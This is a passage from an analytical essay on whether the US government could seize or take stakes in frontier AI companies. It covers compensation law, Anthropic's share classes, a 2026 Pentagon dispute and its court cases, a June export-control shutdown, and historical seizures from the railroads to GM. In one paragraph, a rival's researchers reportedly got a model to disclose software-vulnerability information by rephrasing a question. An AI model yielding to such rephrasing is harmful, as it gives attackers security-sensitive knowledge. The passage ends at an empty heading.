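The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government would owe about $200 million for all the shares, but only $102 million for 51% of them, which would still let it choose the board and the executives. The other shareholders might argue that the government had effectively taken their property too. They would have a good case if it shut the company down, and a much weaker one if it ran the business more or less as before.

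Compensation depends on what the owner loses, not on what the government gains. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner of a tugboat taken during the Second World War couldn't claim the increase in its price caused by the government's own demand for tugs. By the same reasoning, if the Pentagon suddenly needed Claude to run its cyber defenses, Anthropic's shareholders probably couldn't claim more compensation because the need was urgent.

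The government can also seize a company first and pay its owners later. Owners normally sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and a case of this size could take years. They would get interest, but they usually couldn't stop the seizure. The government would also have to pay for model weights and secret training methods, which are harder to value than shares. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can count as property under the Fifth Amendment.

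### Could the government buy control of Anthropic cheaply?

Taking 51% of the shares works only if votes and ownership go together. At Anthropic they don't. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
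| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | None |

If the government bought 51% of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have only about 25% of the general vote, because all Class A shares together carry 49.9%. Even if it bought every Class A share, the founders could still outvote it, and the trust would still choose most of the board. At Anthropic's early-December value of about $1.4 trillion, either purchase would be extremely expensive and wouldn't give the government control.

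Porcaro suggests that the government could take only the Class T and Class F shares. Together they control the whole board and the general vote, but they have no claim on Anthropic's profits. The government would owe their holders something, since control of Anthropic is worth money, but the price might be far below $1.4 trillion, perhaps even "downright affordable". Ordinary shareholders might get little or nothing, because they would keep their shares and because the prospectus warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put the company's public purpose ahead of profit.

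The share classes support the part of this argument about how the government could take control. The government might not need Class F, the founders' share, to run the company, because Class T elects a majority of the board, and that majority can normally replace the chief executive. It would need Class F to control the remaining directors and shareholder votes.

The discount is less certain because neither class trades on a market, so a court would have to estimate what control is worth. The trustees would lose no money, since they have no financial stake in the company, but the founders would lose something that a buyer might pay a lot for. If a court valued control at 1% of the company, the government would owe $14 billion. At 20%, which is within the range of premiums that buyers often pay over the market price in ordinary takeovers, it would owe $280 billion.

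Ordinary shareholders could also claim more than Porcaro expects if the government ran Anthropic as a weapons laboratory. If it canceled most business contracts and the shares fell 30%, shareholders would lose about $420 billion and would certainly sue. They might lose the case, because courts don't compensate shareholders for every government decision that lowers the value of their shares. But their case would be stronger the more the government changed the business. The discount is most plausible if the government keeps running Anthropic as a business and changes only who is in charge.

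Current law doesn't clearly authorize the government to seize shares either. The plant-seizure statutes cover facilities, and Title I of the Defense Production Act covers orders and allocation, but neither mentions shares. Founders' shares at many technology companies also lose their extra votes when someone else acquires them. If Anthropic's founders had agreed to a similar rule, the government might gain very little voting power by seizing Class F. A new act of Congress could deal with both problems. Porcaro concedes that the approach would be novel and that a court might be skeptical, but thinks a government might take the risk in an emergency.

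Other AI companies could be vulnerable in the same way. A nonprofit holds about 26% of OpenAI's stock but appoints the whole board, so the government could try to take over the power to appoint directors without taking investors' shares. At Alphabet, founders and other insiders hold shares with ten votes each. These shares have the same economic rights as ordinary shares, which would make them harder to get at a discount, and taking them would also give the government control of Alphabet's search and advertising businesses.

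### Why a crash would make a seizure cheaper

Compensation normally follows market value at the time of the seizure, so an 80% fall beforehand would cut compensation by 80%, as the table shows. The last row assumes that a court values control of Anthropic at 5% of the company.

| What the government takes | Cost before the crash | Cost after an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
| All of Porcaro's example company | $200 million | $40 million |
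| 51% of that company | $102 million | $20.4 million |
| All of Anthropic's ordinary shares | $1.4 trillion | $280 billion |
| Only Anthropic's controlling shares | $70 billion | $14 billion |

The government would also get the company's cash. Anthropic has about $264 billion available, much of it in cash, so a price of $280 billion would be only about $16 billion more than that. Such a low price would mean that investors expected the cash to be spent on computing contracts. The government would take over those contracts too, unless it put Anthropic through bankruptcy or Congress canceled them.

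If a company was already insolvent, the government could end up paying its shareholders close to nothing. In 2015 a judge awarded nothing to shareholders of the insurer AIG for a stake the government had taken in 2008, because the company would have gone bankrupt without the rescue. OpenAI's shareholders could face the same argument if the company had run out of money before the government stepped in.

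When courts set compensation for a seized company, they normally ignore any fall in its value caused by the government's threat to seize it, so that the government doesn't benefit from the threat. Separating that fall from the effect of a war would be very difficult. If Anthropic's shares fell 60% when war began and another 20 percentage points after a senator called for nationalization, economists hired by each side would dispute how much of the second fall was due to the senator's call.

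A closed stock exchange might help the shareholders. The last official price could date from before the war, and they would ask to be paid that price. The government would point to the much lower prices that a few frightened sellers had since accepted in private sales, as in the London trading of Russian shares in 2022. A judge would have to choose between the two.

If the US military destroyed a data center to stop a nearby enemy from capturing model weights, the government could argue that it owed the owner nothing. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1952, when it decided that oil companies were owed nothing for terminals in Manila that the US Army had blown up to keep them from the Japanese.

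## How far had the US government gone with AI companies by the end of 2026?

By December 2026 the US government had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, barred its models from military systems, and caused two of those models to go offline for part of June. It hadn't nationalized a frontier AI company, though President Trump had spoken favorably about the public owning stakes in several.

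### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already selling to the military when the dispute began. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, says the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. That language would let the Pentagon use Claude for anything legal, and the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was legal.

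US law does not fully prohibit either use that Anthropic wanted to rule out. American agencies can buy location and browsing data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model like Claude could combine such data into a profile of almost anyone. No American law bans weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon has a policy on human judgment in the use of force, but it can rewrite it.

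Hegseth called the refusal an attempt to "seize veto power" over military decisions, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. He had a point, since a commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work. But a supplier can normally decline to sell, and the buyer goes elsewhere. This dispute was unusual because the Pentagon wasn't content to do that.

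On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept the new terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials at the meeting threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the company's agreement or to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of government systems. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the military needed Claude and the second that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use.

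Anthropic refused on February 26. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and Anthropic learned of it by email the next day. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

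American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran at the time. The long removal period suggests that the Pentagon couldn't stop using it immediately, whatever it thought of the company.

The US government didn't carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Ordering the company to supply Claude on new terms would have raised the unsettled question of whether Claude on those terms counts as a different product, and the Pentagon had other AI companies to turn to. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*).

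### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to fight in two courts because, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) points out, the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One is a defense procurement law that covers sabotage by "an adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

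In the first case, a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of the First Amendment, as Nolan reported. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) dates the ruling to August 27.

Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under the 2018 law, whether the Pentagon or one of its contractors used it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because that exclusion remained in force, the victory in California did not return Claude to the Pentagon.

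On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress itself had described the threats it had in mind in rather different terms.

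The decision could matter to other contractors too. A contractor that refuses the Pentagon's terms may lose its own contract, and other contractors may also have to stop using its products in their military work. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, including some that sell to the government, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic has similarly warned that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

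As of November 20, the D.C. Circuit hadn't decided whether to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed a panel that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, though. A rehearing would take months, and the losing side could then ask the Supreme Court to intervene.

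The Supreme Court ruled on Truman's seizure of the steel mills within 55 days, but Anthropic had to wait 200 days after it sued to get even a D.C. Circuit panel's ruling. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude was September 2, about three weeks before the panel ruled, so even a win would have come after the military had rebuilt much of its work around other companies' models.

### The June order that took two models offline

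On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Ten days later Anthropic announced it was taking offline its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them.

The department acted under its power to control exports. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so an export rule can apply in a San Francisco office. Anthropic has customers worldwide and probably couldn't check the nationality of everyone who used its models through an employer's account. That would explain why a ban on some users led to a shutdown for everyone.

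It is unclear whether export law covers this case, because customers only send Claude questions and receive answers, while the model's weights stay in a data center. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* describes a lawsuit in which one customer argued that the Commerce Department had no authority over models hosted this way. The government would presumably respond that some of Claude's answers are themselves sensitive technology. If a judge accepted this argument, the department would have a way to control almost any AI service.

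The trouble reportedly started with Amazon, which rents computing power to Anthropic and also competes with it. According to Roytburg, media reports say that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon told the White House. Some reports say it told Anthropic first. Amazon may have been sincerely alarmed, but in an emergency officials might likewise depend on a lab's suppliers and competitors for their view of how dangerous its models are.

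Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal in any model that can write secure code. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized the letter. One signer, Chris Wysopal, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials had decided. He also pointed out that companies used these models to find flaws in their own code, so the shutdown hurt defenders as well as attackers.

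The department lifted the controls before the end of the month, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic's senior technical staff had gone to Washington on the first weekend to argue against them. The company could withstand the interruption because its revenue more than doubled that quarter. A company already short of cash might have lost customers it couldn't replace.

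### Talk of public stakes

While the Pentagon and the Commerce Department were restricting Anthropic, the White House was talking about sharing in the industry's profits. On June 5 Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Three days earlier Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to transfer half of the largest AI companies' stock to a public fund. Trump's version was much milder. He spoke of giving the public "pieces" of the companies, and thought people would like AI better if they shared in its success.

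The idea came partly from the industry. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, cites a report by the news site NOTUS that Sam Altman first pitched it to Trump in early 2025. In the version being discussed, the companies would give up shares voluntarily, and American households might receive the returns as dividends. By July Altman was proposing the 5% stakes that Moon described.

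At recent valuations, 5% of OpenAI and 5% of Anthropic would together be worth about $130 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American household. Households wouldn't see that money unless the government sold the shares or the companies began paying dividends, and OpenAI is far from making a profit. Altman probably offered a 5% stake because it would cost far less than Sanders's 50%, and because a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if the company failed.

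A source told Reuters at the start of July that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, PYMNTS reported.

David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI and crypto adviser, opposed nationalizing AI. He wrote that it would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that conservatives should fear a central government AI even more than a central bank's digital currency. He warned that such a system could monitor Americans, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He also said AI executives had brought this on themselves by predicting mass job losses.

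This is a strong argument against officials running an AI company, but a weaker one against a 5% stake with little or no say in decisions. The government also didn't need shares to put pressure on Anthropic in February. A small stake instead creates a conflict of interest. If the Treasury had held 5% of Anthropic in June, the Commerce Department's order could have reduced the value of the government's investment, and some officials might have wanted to overlook a real danger to protect it.

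### The Intel precedent

The government has already done something like this with Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to buy about 10% of the chip maker for $8.9 billion, nearly all of which it had already promised Intel in grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two weeks earlier Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, but Tan kept his job.

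Intel was struggling and needed the money. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI could still raise billions from private investors and Anthropic had more investors than it needed, so neither was under the same pressure. A financial shock would put them in a position much closer to Intel's. If OpenAI could no longer raise money from investors and asked the government for a loan, officials could use the Intel deal as a recent model for asking for shares in return.

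In June, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the Trump administration held stakes in about 20 private companies, including Intel, as Lichtenberg reported. Some of these are "golden shares", which may carry no right to profits but let the holder block certain decisions. The government has one in U.S. Steel, for example, and can use it to stop the company from moving its headquarters or closing some of its plants. A golden share in an AI company could let officials block a move abroad or the sale of its model weights, and the government wouldn't have to pay for a large stake.

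Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said in June that he had been warning other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Karp tends to speak dramatically, his company sells software to the government, and he was partly telling the executives to stop boasting about replacing workers. Still, his warning shows that people near the top of the industry took the possibility seriously before any catastrophe.

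### Would the government bail them out?

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a conference that the company hoped for a federal "backstop" to help it finance chips, but the administration said no. With such a guarantee, if a bank lent OpenAI $10 billion for a data center and OpenAI couldn't repay it, the government would cover the loss. Banks would therefore accept a lower interest rate, and taxpayers would carry the risk.

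Friar withdrew the word within hours. Altman said that OpenAI didn't want government guarantees for its data centers and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. Sacks, then still in the White House, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five major AI companies, so if one failed, others would take its place.

That makes sense if OpenAI loses to its competitors, but not if a war closes the markets to all of them at once. The five companies also depend heavily on one another, so one failure could hurt the others. A government could keep its promise not to rescue a badly run company and still decide to rescue companies hurt by a war.

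A promise like this doesn't bind anyone either. By June 2026, Sacks had left the job and Trump was talking about government stakes. Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That seems a little unfair to Altman's proposal, under which the government would pay nothing for its shares. The phrase would be fair if the government bought new shares from a company running out of cash, because the company would be getting public money after private investors had refused to fund it.

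### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to describe its political risks in its IPO prospectus, and wrote that its public positions on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, officials could investigate the company, apply rules to it that they don't apply to its rivals, treat it worse in awarding contracts, or make it harder for its foreign staff to get visas. The prospectus doesn't mention Trump by name, though he had attacked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel".

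Anthropic also listed disputes that were still open, including the Pentagon case, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of the Commerce Department's export controls. Regulators might also investigate its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom on antitrust grounds. The company said it expected to continue its political advocacy anyway.

Anthropic was more worried about its other customers than about the Pentagon's money. Nolan reported that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that some customers might delay buying or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) also mentions lost revenue and disruption to the business. For example, a bank that had built its fraud checks on Fable 5 would have good reason to ask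 what would happen if the government turned it off again.

Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic's prospectus covers nationalization. Nolan lists the prospectus's political risks under a heading that includes "possible nationalization." Porcaro, writing two weeks later, thinks the filing may omit the risk that the government seizes control of the company at a steep discount. Both could be right if Anthropic warned about nationalization in general but didn't discuss a seizure of only its controlling shares. Either way, investors had plenty of warning about political trouble and still valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

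Porcaro also thinks AI companies may have only themselves to blame if the government seizes them. They have spent years telling the public that their work is dangerous and that nobody should trust them to handle it alone, and officials who wanted a reason to step in could quote those statements.

### Would the government act the same way in an emergency?

The government has shown that it will coerce an AI company when it can do so quickly and cheaply. Neither the Pentagon's ban nor the June order needed a vote in Congress, took more than a few weeks to prepare, or cost much. A president in a major war would have the same tools, and the public would be much more willing to accept their use.

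The coercion didn't work very well, though. Anthropic never accepted the Pentagon's terms, and it could hold out because it hardly needed the money. After a catastrophe, it might not be able to refuse.

The Pentagon could ban Claude without losing access to frontier models because OpenAI, Google and xAI were also willing to sell to it. If bombing or bankruptcy left only one company with a working frontier model, banning it would hurt the military more than the company. Officials would then have a much stronger reason to order the company to supply its model, which they threatened to do in February but didn't.

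The government's reluctance to own these companies is weaker evidence of what it would do after a catastrophe. In 2026 they were worth a trillion dollars or more each, and investors were still willing to fund them. Buying one would have been extremely expensive, and none needed rescuing. Intel, which was in trouble, gave the government a tenth of its shares. Talk of a 5% stake while the AI companies were doing well therefore doesn't rule out a much larger one after a crash.

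The courts would probably give AI companies some protection, but slowly. The California judge ruled against the Pentagon on a national security matter, and the D.C. Circuit might still do so. But the dispute was unresolved in late November, more than eight months after Anthropic sued, whereas officials could copy a model's weights in a day.

All of this evidence comes from one administration, and most of it concerns Anthropic, which that administration disliked. OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House, and officials might treat it more gently than Anthropic even in the same emergency. A different president would handle a catastrophe in 2029 or later, and would inherit the powers and court rulings from these disputes but perhaps not this administration's dislike of Anthropic.

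## What happened when governments took over companies in earlier wars and crises?

Governments that took over companies in earlier wars usually kept the managers, promised to compensate the owners and returned the business within a few years. Governments that rescued failing firms often replaced the chief executive, and shareholders lost most or all of their investment, but the state usually sold its stake once the firm had recovered. These cases are a fair guide to what might happen to an AI company in a financial shock, but they are a poor guide to what might happen in a worse crisis.

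### American railroads, 1917–1920

In early November 1917, seven months after the United States entered the First World War, more than 180,000 loaded freight cars stood at East Coast ports, according to Financial History (2024). Ships bound for Europe couldn't leave because their coal hadn't arrived. The railroads had been trying to clear the congestion voluntarily for most of the year. Their regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, told Congress that voluntary efforts would never be enough. It recommended that the government either suspend most antitrust law so the railroads could operate as one, or take them over.

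President Wilson took over the railroads under a clause in a 1916 Army spending law and put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of them. In his proclamation (1917), Wilson told the companies' directors, officers and employees to carry on as usual until McAdoo ordered otherwise. McAdoo divided the network into seven regions and appointed experienced railroad executives to run them, on the understanding that they would stop working for their own companies' benefit. The executives pooled engines, cars and terminals, and sent freight by the fastest route regardless of who owned the track.

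Congress settled the terms three months later, in the Federal Control Act of March 1918. The act guaranteed the owners their average past income and promised to return their property in about the same condition as when the government took it. The companies needed the president's approval to issue shares or bonds, or to pay more than their usual dividends. Federal control had to end within 21 months of the ratification of a peace treaty.

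The government spent $1.12 billion more than it took in during the 26 months it ran the railroads, according to an official estimate that Time reported a few years later. It spent another $536 million guaranteeing the companies' earnings for six months after it returned the lines in March 1920, and the companies claimed $768 million more for poor maintenance. The companies also did badly at first after they got the lines back. The large railroads' net earnings fell from $516 million in 1919 to $62 million in 1920, according to the Federal Reserve's *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921).

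Congress left the president's wartime power over the railroads in place. Roosevelt took control of them again in December 1943 to prevent a strike. He kept control for only about three weeks and didn't try to run them as one system.

### Telephones and telegraphs, 1918–1919

The case for taking over the telephones was much weaker. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, had wanted the government to own them for years. In June 1918 he told Congress that spies might use the lines and that a strike might paralyze them. Wilson said he would take over the lines only if telegraph workers went on strike (Janson and Yoo 2013, *The Wires Go to War*). The House voted 222 to 4 for a resolution authorizing the takeover, and Wilson signed it on July 16. He announced the takeover six days later, although there was no strike.

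The Post Office did not know how to run a telephone network. When Burleson summoned Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, which owned most of the country's telephones, many people expected him to fire Vail. Instead, the two men got on so well that Vail became Burleson's adviser. The companies' staff kept their jobs and reported to the same managers, and by January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives ran operations.

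AT&T also got a generous contract, in which the government promised to maintain its $8-a-share dividend, pay its taxes and bear any losses. Burleson approved higher charges, which increased the revenue of AT&T's local companies by about 14%, according to Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010). The system still ran at a loss, and the Treasury paid AT&T about $9 million to cover it.

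Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who ran the US telephone system under federal control during World War I, ordered competing telephone companies to plan mergers wherever the public wanted them. Janson and Yoo conclude that he did more than AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, to restore the company's monopoly, which outlasted federal control by decades. A government that ran several AI companies in an emergency might similarly combine their research teams or close the weaker ones, and handing the companies back wouldn't necessarily restore competition.

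By the summer of 1919 hardly anyone wanted federal control to continue. Customers disliked the higher charges, state regulators had lost their power over rates, and the unions had found the government a tougher employer than AT&T. The companies got their lines back at midnight on July 31, more than eight months after the fighting stopped.

AT&T also needed constant investment. Each new telephone required about $150 of capital, and the company installed 168,000 in the first quarter of 1919, for a total of about $25 million. Janson and Yoo think governments struggle to run industries that need this much money and whose technology is changing quickly. Frontier AI companies fit that description even better than AT&T did.

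### Plant seizures in the Second World War

According to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020), the Roosevelt administration seized companies more than four dozen times during labor disputes. It relied at first on the 1940 draft law and then, starting in 1943, on the War Labor Disputes Act, which has since expired. Most of these companies made war materials, and the government seized them mainly to end or prevent strikes.

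The coal mines show how little a seizure could change. When miners went on strike, the secretary of the interior took possession of the mines and named the president of each mining company as its operating manager for the United States. According to the U.S. Court of Claims in *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, the owner of one Tennessee mine had to fly the American flag, put up a notice and give the miners some extra benefits, but could otherwise run the business much as he liked.

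Pewee sued after losing $36,129 while the government held its mine for about five months in 1943. In 1951 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation for taking the mine, but awarded only $2,241, the cost of obeying the government's orders. Four justices would have awarded the whole loss, and another four would have awarded nothing. Under the same rule, a government that ran OpenAI for a few months might not have to cover losses the company would have had anyway. Courts normally award the rent the property could have earned, but nobody would have rented a coal mine during a strike. OpenAI might receive more if other firms were eager to rent its computing capacity.

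Some managers wouldn't cooperate. The Army's official history, in *The Enforcement of Manpower Policies*, describes two of these cases.

Air Associates, a maker of aircraft parts, had resisted its union through a series of strikes. The Army took over its plant in October 1941, improved the company's finances with advance payments, and persuaded the board to replace the managers. The new president reached an agreement with the union, and the Army left after two months. By March the company was behind on its orders again, and production recovered only after the old managers returned in April. This is one small firm, but it suggests that the managers who cause the trouble can also be the ones who know how to run the company.

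At S. A. Woods, a Boston company that made shells, the president and vice president owned a controlling interest, so the Army couldn't get the board to remove them. Instead, it hired a Texas maker of cotton machinery, which ran the company from 1942 until August 1945. Officials kept ordering the company's shells even after the Army could buy them elsewhere for less, partly because the lumber industry needed the woodworking machines the company also made, and the Texas firm didn't want to make those without the more profitable shell contract.

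Anthropic's founders also have shares that let them outvote everyone else on many matters, so the government might have the same problem with them. But officials would have a much harder time finding another company that could run Anthropic, unless they were willing to ask Google or OpenAI.

The seizure of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company with 78,000 employees, caused the most controversy. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey federal orders about its union, so Roosevelt had the Commerce Department seize its Chicago properties in April 1944. When Avery wouldn't leave his office, two soldiers carried him out, and the photograph made front pages across the country. About 60% of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake. The government returned the business in less than two weeks, and Avery kept managing much of it by telephone in the meantime.

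In December, after another strike, the Army seized Montgomery Ward properties in nine cities and kept them until October 1945. Time called the whole episode a "fumbling, inept experiment". The government lost in district court but won on appeal. The war ended before the Supreme Court could decide, so the case set no precedent.

To get scarce supplies, Montgomery Ward had told officials that it was essential to the war effort. Attorney General Francis Biddle used this as evidence that the president could seize the company. The government could easily make a similar argument about an AI company that called itself essential to get electricity or chips after a catastrophe.

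### The synthetic rubber plants, 1942–1955

Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off most of America's natural rubber supply in early 1942. Synthetic rubber for tires existed, but American companies made hardly any of it. The government paid for a new industry through the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender that Congress had allowed to build and own war plants. It then hired tire, oil and chemical companies to run the plants. Because the plants were new, the government had no previous owners to compensate.

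*American Affairs* counts 51 rubber factories and says output grew from 230 tons in 1941 to more than a million in 1945. It puts the factories' cost at about a third of the Manhattan Project's. *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide, says the country spent as much on rubber as on the atomic bomb. The lower figure is more likely, since the bomb cost about $2 billion and the main rubber factories about $500 million.

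The program worked, but the economist Robert Solo, who studied it for the Senate, considered it wasteful (Solo 1958, *Synthetic Rubber*). In *Can Politicians Speed Up Technological Change?*, Streb blames the contracts. The government paid the operators' costs plus a fee, so the operators gained little by saving money. They also had to share their patents, which gave them less reason to invent.

The government kept the plants after the war, put some of them on standby, and reopened those when the Korean War began in 1950. As of January 1952, the government's plants could soon be making 950,000 tons a year, according to a message from President Truman (Truman Library, 1952). Congress ordered their sale in 1953, and in 1955 the government sold nearly all of them, mostly to companies in the industries that had operated them. The sale contracts included a national-security clause meant to keep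 the plants available in an emergency.

A state AGI project could work the same way, with private companies running government-owned data centers. According to Time, the rubber plants still had a book value of $160 million, about a third of what they had cost, when the government sold them after more than a decade. A data center full of twelve-year-old chips, by contrast, would be worth little more than its building and power connection.

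### Ukraine, November 2022

Of the countries in this section, only Ukraine took over companies while a foreign army was on its territory and missiles were hitting its cities. On November 6, 2022, it took the privately held shares in five companies: Motor Sich (aircraft and helicopter engines), Ukrnafta (oil production), Ukrtatnafta (oil refining), AvtoKrAZ (trucks) and Zaporizhtransformator (transformers). The army needed engines, trucks and fuel, and Russia had begun bombing the power grid a month earlier.

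The government took the shares under a martial-law statute on taking property and transferred them to the defense ministry. New managers took over, including one chief executive for both oil companies. Motor Sich already had a vacancy because the security service had arrested its president, Vyacheslav Bohuslaiev, two weeks earlier on suspicion of supplying the Russian military.

The owners got nothing at the time. Under the statute, the state can return the property after martial law ends or pay for it over the following five budget years. Parliament has repeatedly extended martial law. Chinese investors who had tried to buy control of Motor Sich before the invasion were already demanding billions of dollars from Ukraine in international arbitration.

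### Rolls-Royce, 1971–1987

In 1968 Rolls-Royce agreed to supply the American plane maker Lockheed with a new jet engine, the RB211, at a fixed price. The engine was much harder to build than expected. For example, its lightweight fan blades broke when engineers fired a dead bird at them, so the company had to switch to titanium. Development costs more than doubled, and on February 4, 1971 Rolls-Royce went into receivership, a British procedure in which an outsider takes charge of a company on behalf of its lenders.

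The Conservative government of Edward Heath had come to power promising not to prop up failing companies. But the Royal Air Force used Rolls-Royce engines, as did many airlines and foreign air forces. Within two weeks of the company's collapse, Parliament passed a short law that let the government buy the engine business. The car business, which was not needed for defense, went to private investors in 1973.

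The British government bought Rolls-Royce's assets from the receiver, but not its contract to supply Lockheed with RB211 engines. Lockheed had designed its new airliner around the RB211, so it had to agree to pay more. By then Lockheed was nearly bankrupt itself, and Congress had to guarantee $250 million of its loans, which the Senate approved by a single vote. A government that bought an AI company's assets out of bankruptcy might likewise have to rescue a neocloud that had been counting on the company's rent.

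Rolls-Royce's chairman, Lord Cole, stayed on to lead the new company, and the famous engine designer Stanley Hooker came out of retirement to finish the RB211 engine, which became very successful. Shareholders in the old company eventually got part of their money back. Margaret Thatcher's government sold the new company on the stock market in 1987 for about £1.36 billion, but kept a golden share to prevent a foreign takeover.

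### General Motors and AIG, 2008–2013

The insurer AIG had sold banks around the world protection against losses on mortgage debt. When that debt collapsed in September 2008, AIG couldn't make the payments it owed the banks. On September 16, one day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion under its emergency lending powers. In return the government got 79.9% of the company, and the Treasury secretary picked a new chief executive. Total support eventually reached about $182 billion. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012, and the government put its overall profit from the rescue at $22.7 billion.

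AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, thought the government had robbed the shareholders, and his company, Starr International, sued for more than $25 billion. In 2015, Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal right to demand the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing. Two years later, an appeals court threw out his ruling on legality because any such claim belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to sue. The government had sold the shares long before then.

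General Motors ran out of cash a few months after AIG. When the Senate blocked a bill to rescue the car companies, President Bush lent them some of the $700 billion Congress had set aside to rescue financial institutions. In March 2009 the Obama administration made GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign. GM filed for Chapter 11 on June 1 and sold its good assets to a new, government-backed company about 40 days later.

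The Treasury put in about $49.5 billion and got 60.8% of the new GM. Canada, a union health fund and the old company's creditors shared the rest, and the old shareholders got nothing. Obama said he had no interest in running a car company, and officials mostly left daily decisions to the new managers. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013 and lost more than $10 billion on the investment.

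### Uniper, 2022

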